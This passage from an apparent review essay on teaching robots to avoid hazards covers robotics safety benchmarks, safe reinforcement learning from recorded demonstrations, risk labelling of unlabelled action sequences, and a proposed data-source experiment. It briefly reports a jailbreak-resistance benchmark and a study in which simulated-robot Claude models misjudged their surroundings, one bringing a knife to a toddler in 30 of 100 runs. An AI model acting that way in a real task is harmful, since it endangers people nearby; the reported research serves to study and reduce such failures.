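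Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's robotics models perceived injury risks more accurately than Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the next version followed safety instructions even better and stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near.

The newest benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a score of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. However, the same model scored 70.0% on the 300 questions about robot motions, without extra information. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work,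 including transport.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely in written versions of the situations. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this figure does not estimate how often it would happen in a home. Staged practice might teach a model to recognise what it is holding and where it is going, a need that a written test would not reveal.

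### Practising inside a learned boundary

Records and staged hazards can also prepare a machine to practise for itself. Such practice was the most reliable remedy for the passive agents described earlier. In safe fine-tuning, the agent learns a safe region from recorded data, then practises in the real environment while trying to stay inside that region.

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, studied how the recorded data affect this practice. Their simulated agents had to steer to a goal without hitting a block or the walls of a passage. The agents learned from demonstrations that reached the goal and others that deliberately broke the rules, because runs that never touch an obstacle don't show exactly where it begins. During practice, the agents planned with a learned model and updated their safe region after each run.

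Practice failed completely when agents had too few demonstrations. On the simplest task, agents with fewer than 125 demonstrations earned no reward. They often failed to reach the goal, which shrank the safe region until every move looked unsafe and they stayed at the start. In a harder task, where the agent controlled its acceleration but could not observe its speed, no number of demonstrations tested was enough.

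The researchers then made the agents discard recent practice runs when their results were poor. This kept the safe region open, and 25 demonstrations were now enough for the simplest task. However, a run with a poor result may be the one that contains the accident, so a cart that deleted such runs could lose the evidence it needed about the dock edge.

The variety of the demonstrations also mattered. Quessy and colleagues compared 200 demonstrations from a hand-written controller with 200 more varied ones from an exploring agent. Half of each set broke the rules. Agents that learned from the controller's demonstrations reached the goal sooner. Agents that learned from the more varied set started more slowly, but after 50 practice runs they had a larger safe region and a more accurate picture of their surroundings.

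In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2025) address the shortage of recorded accidents. They label a short sequence of actions dangerous if a violation follows within a fixed number of steps. They leave every other sequence unlabelled instead of calling it safe, since it may have ended just before an accident. This method suits the log of a warehouse where a supervisor stops carts before an accident.

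Training then needs an estimate of the error on the truly safe sequences, which nobody has identified. Let λ be the share of all sequences that are dangerous. The estimate is

error on safe sequences = error on unlabelled sequences − λ × error on dangerous sequences,

where "error" means the average penalty for not calling a sequence safe. If the penalty is 0.3 for unlabelled sequences and 2 for known dangerous ones, and λ is 0.1, the safe sequences account for 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. The rest comes from dangers hidden among the unlabelled sequences, and the training no longer pushes the predictor to call those safe. The correction assumes that the recorded accidents resemble the hidden dangers.

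During practice, the agent generates many action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted risk, generates more like them and repeats. It also updates its predictor with the results. Zhang and Guo report better results than earlier methods in simulated robot tasks. But the predictor can learn from a new violation only after the agent has committed it, so it still has to learn to recognize fatal violations from the original data.

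An unsafe boundary in those data would lead the cart into the accident it was supposed to avoid. Suppose the recordings come from a lighter cart that can stop from speed 3 in 2 cells, while the owner's cart needs 3. The learned safe region then includes speed 3 with 2 free cells, which is a dead end for the heavier cart. Practice rewards faster deliveries, so the cart learns to brake later and later, up to the limit the boundary allows. If each run has a 1% chance of entering the dead end, the chance of at least one fall in 100 runs is

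1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The owner can avoid such a fall by running trial stops like those described earlier in a wide aisle, with a strip of tape in place of the dock edge. Whenever the cart crosses the tape, its log records a "fall" that hurt nobody and helps show where the boundary between a safe stop and a real fall lies for this cart. The tape can't reproduce a lorry pulling away, so the owner would have to stage that separately or simulate it.

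### Separating the source from the amount

Staged data usually contain more accidents than ordinary records, so a detector trained on them may do better simply because its training data include more accidents. In WAtcher, 29% of the windows were hazardous, compared with 6% (96 of 1,600) in a sample of motions that the robot's policy proposed by itself. At the 6% rate, a log of ordinary operation would need about 123,000 windows to contain as many hazards as the staged data.

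An experiment could separate the two explanations by training copies of one detector on data from different sources. A simulator could supply all the data without hurting anyone. Each copy would receive the same number of windows, the same share of hazards and the same mix of collisions, drops and other hazard types. The researchers would repeat the comparison at several dataset sizes, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 windows.

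| Source of the hazards | Who chose the motions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | The robot's policy, while doing its task |
| Altered demonstrations | A program |
| Tests the detector requested | The detector |
| The same requested tests, given to a second detector | Another detector |

If the detector trained on ordinary operation did as well as the one trained on altered demonstrations, staging would be useful only as an easy way to collect accidents, and a large enough archive of real accidents could replace it. If the detector trained on altered demonstrations still did better, the way the program chose the motions would matter too. For example, the program can try both a safe and a dangerous motion from the same situation, a pair that ordinary logs seldom contain. A gap between the last two detectors would show how much a learner gains from choosing its own tests, as in the paired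 Atari experiments.

All the detectors would need the same final test, with hazards from every source and some kinds that none of them had been trained on. Otherwise, each might do best on hazards like those in its own training. The test should also include control of a robot, and could follow *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), which gives twelve general models hazardous household instructions and compares how often they judge an instruction risky with how often they cause harm when they carry it out.

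Repeating the experiment with a general model would measure how much staged practice knowledge from text can replace. If the general model needed 1,000 staged windows to match a detector trained from scratch on 16,000, its training on text would have replaced 15,000 windows of staged practice on those hazards.
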